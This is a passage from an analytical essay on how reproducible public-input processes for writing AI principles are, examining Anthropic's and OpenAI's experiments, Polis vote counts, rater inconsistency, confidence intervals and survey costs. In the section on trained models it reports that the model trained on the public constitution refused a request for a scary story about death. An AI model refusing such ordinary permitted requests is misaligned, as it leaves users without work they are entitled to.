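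The simulation therefore has to include the routing rule, so it needs an opinion for every person on every statement the server might show them. In the running example, a statistical model would have to supply 88% of those opinions. Assigning statements at random is less efficient but makes the result much easier to check. A compromise is to choose a tenth of each person's statements at random and use those votes to test for bias in the rest.

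### Tests from the evaluation of AI systems

Researchers have tested similar methods on human ratings of AI output, where another set of raters might also reach a different conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied rankings of machine translation systems. A second evaluation counts as reproducing the first if every statistically significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second, even if it is not significant there. The *stable ranking probability* is the share of pairs of evaluations that meet this standard. The measure gives no credit for partial agreement because almost any evaluation detects differences between very good and very bad systems, and credit for those would hide instability among similar ones.

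The data covered 181 documents, each with 15 translations into German and 13 into Chinese. Three professional translators, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated all the translations of each document, giving nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. Riley and colleagues then simulated hundreds of smaller evaluations by drawing subsets of these ratings. For German, having the same person rate all the translations of a document roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once was better than rating half as many documents twice.

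A similar measure for a selected set of statements could be the probability that every statement significantly above the cut-off in one run, at the 5% level, is above it again in the next. In the running example with evenly spread support, about 80 statements would be significantly above the cut-off in the first run. One or two of them would typically fall below it in the second, and all of them would stay above it in only about one pair of runs in five.

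Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about how to allocate ratings. They fitted statistical models to existing data, including 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. From these models they simulated human raters and two AI systems, one that matched the humans and one that was slightly worse. They then counted how often a statistical test detected the difference between the systems. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common measures. When the measure was the average distance from the human ratings, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each, and using as many as 100 raters on fewer items could work better for the same total number of ratings. When the measure only counted which system came closer on each item, more items with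 fewer ratings each worked better.

The two findings can both be right. In the translation study, a rating error on one document mattered little because the researchers averaged over many documents. Homan and colleagues compared AI systems with the average human rating of each item, so each average had to be accurate. Public input resembles the second case because each statement has its own score and can be selected or rejected separately.

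Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens without this assumption. They used DICES, a set of 350 conversations with an AI system in which the same 123 people had judged the safety of every conversation. In one version of the simulation they drew raters separately for each conversation. In the other, they drew whole raters and used their judgments throughout. These are the smallest numbers of ratings at which a test could tell apart two AI systems when 20% of one system's answers had been altered:

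| Measure of performance | Raters drawn per conversation | Whole raters drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from human ratings | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| F1 score | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Accuracy against the majority rating | 25,000 | not reached at 50,000 |

The F1 score combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The researchers tried only a few budget sizes, so the exact ratios mean little, and for some measures the two versions differed less when more answers were altered. But the direction is consistent, and a second dataset, in which the same people rated batches of 20 comments, also needed larger budgets once the simulation kept each batch's raters together.

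In both fields, the data form a table of people and items in which each person fills in many cells, and a simulation that ignores this structure can underestimate how many participants are needed. For the agreement share of a single statement, whole-person resampling changes almost nothing, as explained above. For totals, overlaps and group-aware scores, it increases the number needed by an amount that depends on how strongly each person's votes are correlated, so the 2.5-fold and 10-fold increases may not apply to a public-input process.

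The analogy does not extend to the purpose of the people and items. Researchers can replace the documents in a translation test because they are examples, but the statements in a public-input process are the candidates for the result, so adding statements instead of votes makes the problem harder. Translation researchers also treat a rater's harshness as measurement error, and Riley and colleagues found that rescaling each rater's scores to a common average and spread improved stability. But a participant who rejects most proposed rules may oppose them, and rescaling those votes would remove an opinion the process is supposed to count. Raters in these studies also judge material that someone else chose, whereas participants in public input often write the statements too.

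### When people change their own answers

Even a perfect sample would not give perfectly repeatable votes, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and their number of dependents. Two groups, of 30 and 82 people, judged 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with only the order of presentation changed.

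On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people in the larger study made their usual choice about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, participants in the two studies departed from their usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. Two randomly picked answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would therefore differ more often, about one time in five in the larger study. People changed their answers more often on decisions they found difficult.

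Boerstler and colleagues measured changes in individuals' answers but not in the group's overall result. If votes on AI behavior were equally changeable, asking the same 120 people again about an evenly split statement would typically move the share who agree by about four percentage points. Asking 120 new people would typically move it by about 6.5. Much of the difference between two runs on a divisive statement could therefore come from indecision rather than a change of participants.

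The standard error already includes the effect of such wavering, but the margin between a statement's support and the cut-off becomes smaller. Suppose that 80% of the public favors a rule, but one answer in ten is reversed. A large run will find 74% support. With a cut-off of 70%, the margin shrinks from ten points to four, and the number of votes needed to select the statement in 95% of runs rises from 44 to about 330.

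Some answers may not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position* about the human ratings that developers use to train AI models. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. *Position* argues that combining such answers can give a precise measurement of something that is not a preference.

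The evidence comes from two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100: PRISM, which has ratings of AI conversations, and PluriHarms, which has ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. In PRISM, people who rated nearly identical exchanges gave them scores at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of cases. One person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. The figure for PluriHarms was 35.7%, but this includes pairs of requests that differed in harmfulness. Among pairs that differed only in wording, 16.7% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

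This last comparison rests on only three pairs of requests, and a 100-point scale leaves more room for inconsistency than a choice between agree, disagree and pass. The share of public-input votes that are as arbitrary as the chatbot ratings may be a few percent or much higher. Organizers could check by inviting some pilot participants back a week later, repeating one statement exactly and rewording another. With 200 people, their estimate of how often answers change would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

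Removing inconsistent participants is risky. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. More consistent raters judged requests to be more harmful on average. They may have thought harder, but anyone who gives nearly everything a high score will also look consistent. In public input, such a filter would remove the votes of undecided people, and it can be reasonable to be undecided about a new rule for AI. Reporting the result with and without the inconsistent participants shows whether excluding them changes it.

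Wording effects do not average out either. If a different phrasing lowers support by eight points, two runs with the original phrasing will produce similar results, and neither will reveal the effect. For statements close to the cut-off, organizers can show two wordings to randomly chosen halves of the participants and select the statement only if both versions meet the cut-off.

### Reporting what the vote did not decide

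A list of principles has no way to mark the status of statement C, which a second run would select about half the time. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that could, in which a country writing principles for its own AI model marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is *settled* when deliberation leads to a text without serious objection. It is *contested* when a disagreement about values persists after informed discussion and belongs to an identifiable part of the public. The document then prints the minority's version beside the main one, and whoever asks for this status has to show that the conditions are met. A provision is *underdetermined* when the document deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate under conflicting laws.

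Organizers cannot assign these labels from selection frequencies alone, because none of the labels refers to sampling error. Statement A, with a selection frequency of 99%, is a candidate for the "settled" label, but a fifth of voters did not agree with it, and a vote cannot show whether their objections would remain after discussion. A score near the cut-off does not by itself make Statement C contested, since the people who did not agree with it may have nothing in common. A statement that 90% of one group and 20% of another support in run after run has a very stable result but may well be contested.

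"Underdetermined" is the closest label for C, but it means that people decided to leave something open, and C is open because there were too few votes. A fourth label, such as "undecided by this vote", would distinguish the two cases.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the scheme in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, but it has not yet been tried with real participants. They mainly wanted to see how many ill-intentioned participants it could withstand, and they assumed that honest committee members recognize genuine disagreement 90% of the time. Even without bad actors, the simulated committee approved only 82% of the justified requests for contested status, because more proposals and requests came in than it could review. A public-input process with 90 uncertain statements would face a similar backlog if each one went to a committee. Organizers could send the committee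 only the statements on which the opinion groups clearly differ, and publish the rest with their vote counts and selection frequencies.

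## What the thousand-person experiments could and could not show

Of the processes that developers and their partners have already run, Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project is the closest to the running example. Its organizers published enough detail for others to work out how precise it was.

### From 1,127 proposals to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tracking tools did not let the organizers balance the sample by race. Two screening questions admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The organizers added this filter after many people in pilots without it submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had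 heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a lower bar than having both read about generative AI and discussed it. Another run with the same filter would reproduce any skew this caused.

The organizers started the vote with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on the principles Anthropic already used. They changed the Polis software so that participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. On average, participants stopped at 34 votes, soon after reaching the minimum. In total they cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.

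The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the 1,127 submitted statements, using criteria fixed in advance, and kept 275. It removed about three quarters of the submissions, compared with 45% in the open-ended consultations that Gelauff studied. Besides duplicates and nonsense, it removed proposals that training on principles could not carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. If all 1,127 statements had stayed on the list, they would have averaged only 34 votes each. Strict moderation roughly quadrupled that average but also required more decisions that another team might have made differently.

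Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the organizers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. A cut-off of 0.723 matched the number of statements to the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which kept the two documents comparable in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off. Merging similar statements left 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists them beside the company's own 58 and puts the overlap in concepts at roughly 50%.

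### 1,002 participants or 1,094

Huang and colleagues give the number of participants as 1,002, but their two opinion groups have 708 and 386 members, or 1,094 in total. Their average of 34 votes per person also fits the larger number better, because 38,252 votes would be about 38 each for 1,002 people and just under 35 each for 1,094.

The blog post in which Huang and colleagues announced the experiment contains a likely explanation. They note under its picture of the groups that it shows the raw data, "prior to removing invalid participants and comments". The 1,094 people in the groups, and probably the 38,252 votes, would then come from the data before cleaning, and the 1,002 from the data after it. An average that rounds to 34 votes per person would imply somewhat more than 1,100 voters, which is also plausible because Polis leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its groups.

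The discrepancy has little effect on the precision of the result. Dividing all 38,252 votes by 275 statements gives an average of 139 votes per statement. This is an upper limit, because it includes votes from people whom the organizers later excluded and may include votes on statements that moderators later removed. If the 1,002 valid participants cast 34 votes each, the average is 124. Both averages are slightly above the 120 votes in the running example.

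### How precise the scores were

The figures in this part are calculations from the published totals. Huang and colleagues did not report sampling errors for the scores.

Of 139 votes on a statement, about 90 would come from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If 85% of each group agrees, the group-aware consensus score is 0.72, at the cut-off. The error formula for this score gives a standard error of 0.054 and a 95% interval of about ±0.11. A statement with half the average number of votes has an interval of ±0.15, and the routing probably left some statements with that few.

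If all 1,094 people had voted on every statement, the interval would have been about ±0.04. To reach ±0.03 with 35 votes per person and the same 275 statements, the organizers would have needed about 14,000 participants. Polis has collected votes on that scale. In one conversation Gelauff analyzed, the average statement received almost 3,300 votes, which would narrow the interval in this example to about ±0.02.

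The median score of 0.70 is only 0.02 below the cut-off, less than half a standard error. A statement with a true score of 0.70 had about a one-in-three chance of selection. Scores from 0.61 to 0.83, which include the middle of the list, are all within one interval of the cut-off.

Huang and colleagues list which statements they merged, and counting back from the 75 principles suggests that about 110 statements passed the cut-off. These had scores between 0.723 and 0.96, an average of almost five statements per 0.01. If they were no more crowded near the cut-off than elsewhere, a second run with the same list and a new sample of participants would replace about 14 of them. The real number was probably higher, because scores were more crowded just below the cut-off. Half of the 275 statements scored above 0.70, which leaves about 25 between 0.70 and 0.723.

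A second run of the same size could not have shown that the scores were stable within 0.10. Even if a statement had scored 0.72 both times, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from about -0.13 to 0.13.

The organizers published the anonymized votes and the code that turned them into a constitution, so anyone can resample the participants and count how often each statement is selected. No one appears to have published such a reanalysis. It would replace the rough estimates above with a selection frequency for every principle, and would account for changes in the opinion groups when they are formed again from each sample.

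### Which findings hold up

At this sample size, popular statements reliably pass the cut-off, as long as they are on the list. With a cut-off of 0.723, a statement with a true score of 0.83 would pass in about 99% of runs, and one with a true score of 0.80 in about 94%. A statement with a true score of 0.60 would fail in about 98% of runs. The outcome is less certain for statements with scores in between, and the published constitution does not separate these from the ones that pass reliably.

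The finding that participants mostly agreed with one another on these 275 statements would also almost certainly hold for another thousand people from the same source. Huang and colleagues measured polarization as one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so an index of 1 means an even split and 0 means that everyone voted the same way. The median was 0.25, the index of a statement on which, for example, 82% agreed, 7% disagreed and 11% passed. Each statement's index has considerable sampling error, but these errors largely cancel out in a median over 275 statements.

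That figure is less informative about the public's views on AI in general, because it depends on what people voted on. Few would object to "AI should be respectful", and Huang and colleagues point out that people may agree on a broad principle and still disagree about how to apply it. Both of their examples of statements that divided the groups were seed statements. One put the common good above individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. If the organizers had written more seeds like these, they would probably have measured more polarization.

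Themes are more stable than single statements. One of the main differences Huang and colleagues found between the two constitutions was the public's emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Their list of merged statements has ten entries on objectivity and at least a dozen more on honesty and reliability. If five statements about the same idea each have an independent 50% chance of selection, at least one will be selected in 97% of runs. The public's greater attention to people with disabilities has less support, since that principle combines only three statements. "Choose the response that is most creative" seems to come from just one.

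The experiment can't support claims about exactly which statements belong on the list or in what order. It also can't show that Americans fall into two camps on AI, because Polis would normally report at least two groups even if those camps didn't exist. And because everyone voted on a single list, it can't show that other participants would have proposed the same rules.

### What the trained models add

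To test whether the public's principles made a difference, Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small model it offered at the time. The training differed only in the constitution. The models scored nearly the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3% for the public constitution and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution did slightly better on harmlessness, by a margin Huang and colleagues describe as only just significant.

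The clearest difference was in BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance. On questions from American opinion surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of people across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

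These results offer some reassurance about the unstable part of the list. The two constitutions shared only about half their concepts, yet the models were hard to tell apart on most tests. Replacing 14 borderline statements, many of which repeat ideas elsewhere on the list, would probably change the test scores even less.

The reassurance is limited because the tests did not measure how closely each model followed its principles. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, although some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. Huang and colleagues say this was likely a mistake. Sharing prompts may have made the models more alike than their constitutions would suggest.

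A single principle can also visibly change how a model responds. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution began to tell one, while the public model refused. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", which Anthropic's constitution does not contain. They do not publish scores next to the principles, but if the statement behind this one scored close to 0.723, another thousand participants might well have produced a model that tells the story.

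A direct test would be to train another model on a constitution from a second sample of participants and compare it with the first. The organizers would also have to train a model on one of the constitutions twice, with different random starting points, to see how much two models differ when the public's input is the same. Huang and colleagues found the training harder than expected and doubt they could have managed it without close help from the people who developed the method, so such a test would take a lot of experts' time.

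### OpenAI's survey of 19 countries

In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants judged examples of model behavior instead of voting on rules. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

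OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A thousand people are enough to make the 80% figure precise, because it averages over everyone's answers to every prompt. Even if each participant's many answers carried no more information than one answer, the sampling error from the choice of people would be only about ±2.5 percentage points. The choice of prompts adds at most about the same amount of error. Anthropic's process had a similar number of participants, but the results it relied on were much less precise because it had to accept or reject each statement separately.

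The average is less certain if the participants are meant to represent the world. Suppose that national averages typically differ from the overall average by nine points, as in the earlier example with 20 countries. Because a third of the participants lived in one country, the sample would then give only as much precision as about 130 independent participants, and the interval would grow to roughly ±7 points. The claim that people "largely agree" would still be reasonable, but the English requirement and the choice of prompts could shift the average in ways the interval does not account for.

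Results for single prompts are far less precise. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that OpenAI researchers built from the same survey, contains 986 prompts with an average of 16.7 participants each. With that many participants and a public evenly split between two responses, the estimated share preferring either one has a margin of error of about ±24 points. If 60% of the public prefers one response, a majority of 17 participants will favor the other about one time in five. If two-thirds prefer it, this happens about one time in 13.

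The data cannot show how opinion on a prompt differs between countries. Five or six people living in the United States would have seen a typical prompt, along with about 11 from the other 18 countries combined. Across the whole survey, those 18 countries averaged 37 participants each, which is enough for a rough national average over all prompts, with an interval of up to ±13 points.

OpenAI reported 95% intervals, computed by resampling, for agreement with individual sections of the Model Spec. These intervals show how much a section's average agreement might vary. They do not cover the later steps, in which the company turned disagreements into changes to the document.

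### From disagreements to changes in the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of finding changes. In one, a researcher read the participants' rankings and explanations and proposed edits, and an AI model checked whether the explanations supported them. In the other, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed edits, and kept those that brought the Model Spec Ranker closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI ran this automated method on large batches of conversations and on one conversation at a time, and the proposals overlapped substantially. The overlap is evidence that the results are stable across those two ways of analyzing the data, but both runs used the same participants.

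When an edit is checked against the same rankings that suggested it, the check favors edits that fit the particular people in the sample. With 17 people per prompt, some apparent disagreements with the Model Spec will be due to chance, and an edit can improve the match by fitting those too. Organizers can guard against this by setting aside some participants and testing the proposals only on them. OpenAI does not describe such a test, and it acknowledges that it did not take the final proposals back to participants.

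Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy, planned product changes and risks that individual prompts could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Changes to the rules with the highest authority were the least likely to pass. Because the survey was one of several influences on the outcome, a second survey with identical rankings could lead to different edits if the reviewers had changed their minds, and quite different rankings could lead to the same edits. More participants would make the survey evidence more reliable but would not determine what the reviewers decide.

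### A follow-up with new participants

*CoVal* also comes closest to a repeated run. In the original survey, participants saw six criteria for each prompt, such as whether a response should present both sides of an argument. They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

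When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. To calculate how well a response meets the full set of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion by the fourth root of its number of ratings, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts only twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. This preserves unusual views, which was one purpose of the full dataset, but it also means that a different sample could change the criteria for a prompt considerably.

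The follow-up tested whether the criteria could predict which new responses people would prefer. It covered 140 of the prompts and had 982 participants: 685 from the original survey, who saw only prompts they had rated before, and 297 new people from 31 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked three responses, two of which were rewrites of the earlier favorite.

In both groups, people preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings for a prompt, the scores matched the combined order for about three quarters of the pairs. The similar results in both groups suggest that the criteria reflect more than the tastes of the people who wrote them. Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement among participants, since no score can match two people who prefer opposite responses.

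This is evidence that the criteria are useful for people outside the original sample, but it doesn't show that new participants would have written the same criteria or reversed the same parts of the Model Spec. Testing that would have required the 297 newcomers to repeat the original task. Even then, there would have been at most about 42 newcomers per prompt, and having only 17 original respondents would have limited the comparison.

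Hitzig and colleagues also used the criteria to compare five versions of GPT-5 and calculated intervals by resampling the conversations 1,000 times. These intervals show how the models' scores might change with other prompts, but not with other participants, because every resample keeps the original participants' criteria and ratings. When comparing human preferences, the researchers did account for one person's answers being related. They describe their sample as too small for strong claims about how people in general would respond.

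### More votes on a longer list

Additional votes may not raise the number of votes per statement if the list of statements is also longer, as happened in a study with a newer version of Polis. For *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill recruited over 1,000 Americans with quotas for characteristics such as gender, race and region. Participants cast 87,317 votes, or 77 per person, which is more than twice the per-person figure in Anthropic's experiment. But the list had about 150 seed statements and about 1,000 from participants, after moderators had removed 300 others, so the average statement received only about 76 votes. This was a little over half as many as in Anthropic's process and close to the median of Gelauff's consultations.

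Polis found two groups here too, with 773 and 273 members. The smaller group cast only about 20 votes on the average statement. A group-aware consensus score of 0.72, with equal support in both groups, would have an interval of about ±0.16. If the same people had spread the same number of votes over 275 statements, the interval would have been about ±0.08.

Kroner Dale and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how Americans think about AI, and a long list of statements suits that purpose because it covers more concerns. They report broad agreement across the groups that social media should label AI-made posts and that children should learn critical thinking before relying on AI. As in Anthropic's process, such themes are probably more stable than any one statement about them. The same votes would be a less precise basis for a list of rules than Anthropic's votes were, even though there were more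 than twice as many.

In the June 2023 process on AI risks, participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements but all of the top five. If every statement had an equal chance of reaching the top five, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so the chances were probably not equal. Participants may have named concerns that the organizers had missed. Statements added during a process also tend to receive fewer votes than those present from the start, and the resulting larger sampling error makes them more likely to land at either end of a ranking. Vote counts for each statement would help to separate these explanations.

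### Larger processes and public forums

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for more than 1,500 people that ends in a written policy. Participants discuss the issue on an online platform, and software looks for points of agreement across different parts of the public. GPT-4 turns these points into policy clauses, and experts and members of the public help revise them before a final vote. The organizers tested the process three times with the American public, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

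These three tests each dealt with a different topic, so they were not repeated runs. They show that the process can produce a policy with strong support across demographic groups more than once. The final vote can also be precise with fairly few people, since everyone judges the same text. With 500 voters chosen at random, the margin of error would be at most ±4.4 points. But high support for the finished policy does not mean another group would have written a similar one. Two groups could produce conflicting policies on vaccine information and each approve its own by a wide margin.

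vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, a project on AI governance, reports that it engaged over 1,000 people and found at least 70% agreement on 307 of 389 statements in one exercise. A total like this can be fairly stable across runs even when individual statements cross the 70% threshold, because some will rise above it while others fall below. Who took part is a larger source of uncertainty. The organizers had no budget for recruitment and asked participants to bring in others. People who join through friends and colleagues tend to resemble those who invited them, so a second run that started with other people could reach a different part of the public, and sampling formulas cannot measure that difference.

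Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has gathered public input on AI through forums where people discuss proposals before giving their views. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues at Stanford University analyzed one of them in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). BIT, which designed and ran a forum on principles for AI chatbots, says participants weighed hard choices and gave their views on a set of recommendations. When everyone rates the same recommendations, votes are not spread thinly, as they are in the Polis processes. A thousand randomly chosen people would give an interval of about ±3 points on each recommendation.

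However, discussion makes participants' answers less independent. Suppose people talk in groups of ten, and 5% of the variation in their final answers comes from differences between groups. The 1,000 participants then provide about as much precision as 690 independent participants, which widens the interval from ±3.1 to ±3.7 points. This loss of precision is modest compared with the loss from dividing the votes among hundreds of statements. The organizers also choose the recommendations in advance, so a second forum with the same recommendations would not show what participants might have proposed themselves.

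A forum can also measure how attitudes change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, about Meta's second forum, reports that people who used AI and people who did not held more similar attitudes afterwards. To show that this effect is stable, another forum would have to find a similar change, rather than the same level of support.

### The processes compared

The intervals in the table are calculated for a single statement or choice with 80% agreement, as if the participants were a simple random sample. Votes per item are averages, and a dash means no count is available. The count for the *CoVal* follow-up is an estimated maximum that assumes returning participants had originally rated the selected prompts as often as the others.

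| Process | Participants | Statements or prompts | Votes per item | 95% interval | Repeated with the same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 (1,094 in the groups) | 275 statements | at most 139 | ±7 points | No |
| Ranking of AI risks, June 2023 | 1,000 | 136 statements | — | — | No |
| Policy process described by Konya and colleagues, 2023 | over 1,500 | clauses of a policy | — | — | No, three runs on different topics |
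| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | about 1,000 | 986 prompts after cleaning | 16.7 | ±19 points | No |
| Follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues | 982, of whom 297 were new | 140 prompts | about 54 | ±11 points | In part, with new responses to the same prompts |
| Polis study by Kroner Dale and colleagues | over 1,000 | about 1,150 statements | about 76 | ±9 points | No |

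## What larger processes cost and which designs need fewer people

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about a thousand people, and several of the claims examined so far would take ten or twenty times as many. Whether organizers can afford that depends on which of their costs grow with the number of participants. Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Survey Costs*, a summary of a workshop for about 100 survey specialists, separate fixed costs, which a project has whatever its sample size, from variable costs, which rise with it. For a public-input process the total is roughly

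$$C = F + N\,(r + m\,w),$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of design, moderation, translation and analysis, $N$ the number of participants, $r$ the recruitment fee per person, $m$ the minutes each person spends, and $w$ the pay per minute.

The two kinds of cost are harder to separate in practice. One presentation at the workshop compared contracts from 28 countries in the same European survey and found that vendors disagreed widely about which items were fixed. Olson and colleagues also report that little data existed on how budgets divide between the two kinds.

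Moderation takes more work as the number of participants grows, unless the organizers stop accepting statements at some point. Participants in Anthropic's process submitted 1,127 statements. If two moderators each spent two minutes on every statement, that would take 75 hours of work. With 26,000 participants submitting at the same rate, it would take almost 2,000 hours.

### Prices for 1,000, 10,000 and 26,000 people

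In the conversations Gelauff studied, people took seven or eight seconds per vote, so 30 votes take about four minutes. The following prices are for a ten-minute session, which leaves six minutes for instructions, background questions and writing a statement.

The cheapest source of participants is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. According to *What is your pricing?* by Prolific, an online recruitment platform, companies pay a fee of about 43% on top of what participants earn, and universities and non-profits pay 33%. Samples that match the population on basic characteristics cost nothing extra. Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute session costs a company $2.86 per participant.

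The operator of a probability-based panel invites people chosen at random. RAND, an American research organization, charges $37,000 for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 adults, $49,500 for 1,500 and $62,000 for 2,000. These prices fit a fixed $12,000 plus $25 per person. RAND publishes no standard prices for larger samples, so the amounts for those samples in this table assume the same formula.

| Participants | 95% interval at 80% support | Opt-in panel | Probability-based panel |
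|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±7.2 points | $2,900 | $37,000 |
| 4,000 | ±3.6 points | $11,400 | $112,000 |
| 10,000 | ±2.3 points | $28,600 | $262,000 |
| 26,000 | ±1.4 points | $74,300 | $662,000 |

The intervals are for one statement in the running example. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 participants halves the error and quadruples the variable cost, from $25,000 to $100,000 on the probability-based panel. The total cost only triples because the fixed cost stays the same.

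Organizers' fixed costs can easily exceed the price of an opt-in sample. RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing* lists $300 an hour for survey design and at least $50,000 for a short report. At those rates, 60 hours of design, 75 hours of moderation and one report come to about $90,000. A process with 1,000 opt-in participants would then cost $93,000, only $8,000 less than one with 4,000. OpenAI gave each of its ten grant teams $100,000, which on these assumptions would have covered a process with about 3,500 participants.

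Translation adds to the fixed costs for every language, by an amount that depends on the number of statements. Offering 250 statements in 20 languages, including the original, takes 4,750 translations, compared with 760 for 40 statements.

Panel capacity also limits sample size. RAND's panel has 13,000 adults, and according to RAND's *American Life Panel (ALP)*, 70% to 80% of members usually complete a survey, so inviting everyone would produce about 10,000 responses. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports 903,524 interviews in 315 client surveys on a large American panel, or about 2,900 per survey. A sample of 26,000 would be nine times that average.

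Real panels are also less precise than simple random samples of the same size, because pollsters weight the answers to match the population. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed a special population in 2025 and received 3,357 responses. The design effect was 1.70, so the survey was as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,975 people. With similar weighting, the organizers would need 44,000 people instead of 26,000.

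### A first vote to make a shortlist and a second to measure it

Each run needs 26,000 participants to show that support for all 250 statements stays within five points. A two-stage design needs far fewer people but supports a narrower claim. In the first stage, 1,000 participants write and screen statements as in the running example, and the organizers use the votes to pick a shortlist of 40. In the second stage, new participants vote on all 40.

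For the whole shortlist to pass the equivalence test 80% of the time, each statement has to pass with probability $0.8^{1/40} \approx 0.9944$. This gives $z_{\beta/2} = 2.77$, and at 80% support

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1.645 + 2.77)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 2{,}500.$$

Everyone votes on every statement, so 2,500 votes per statement require 2,500 people. Testing fewer statements lowers the votes needed on each by only about a fifth, from 3,160 to 2,500. Most of the reduction in participants comes from having each person vote on every statement, rather than on 30 of 250 as in the running example.

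| | 250 statements, 30 votes each | Shortlist of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | none | 1,000 people |
| Each run of the final vote | 26,000 people | 2,500 people |
| Total with two runs | 52,000 people | 6,000 people |
| Opt-in panel | $149,000 | $17,000 |
| Probability-based panel | $1.3 million | $186,000 |

If the shortlisted statements divide the public evenly, each run needs 3,900 people. Weighting like NORC's raises the 2,500 to about 4,250. Some people will also skip statements, though probably not many. On Polis lists short enough to finish, the typical participant voted on 93% of the statements.

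A fixed list of 40 statements also fits into an omnibus survey, in which several clients share the same respondents and pay per question. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus* reaches 1,000 adults from a probability-based panel every two weeks, and NORC counts up to four statements on the same rating scale as one question. If agree, disagree and pass qualify as a rating scale, 40 statements cost $9,250. Three waves would reach 3,000 people for $27,750, less than half of RAND's rate for 2,500. That sample is large enough for a tolerance of about six points if the design effect is 1.7. YouGov, a polling company, combines three statements into one question, so the same list would cost $10,800 for 2,000 adults.

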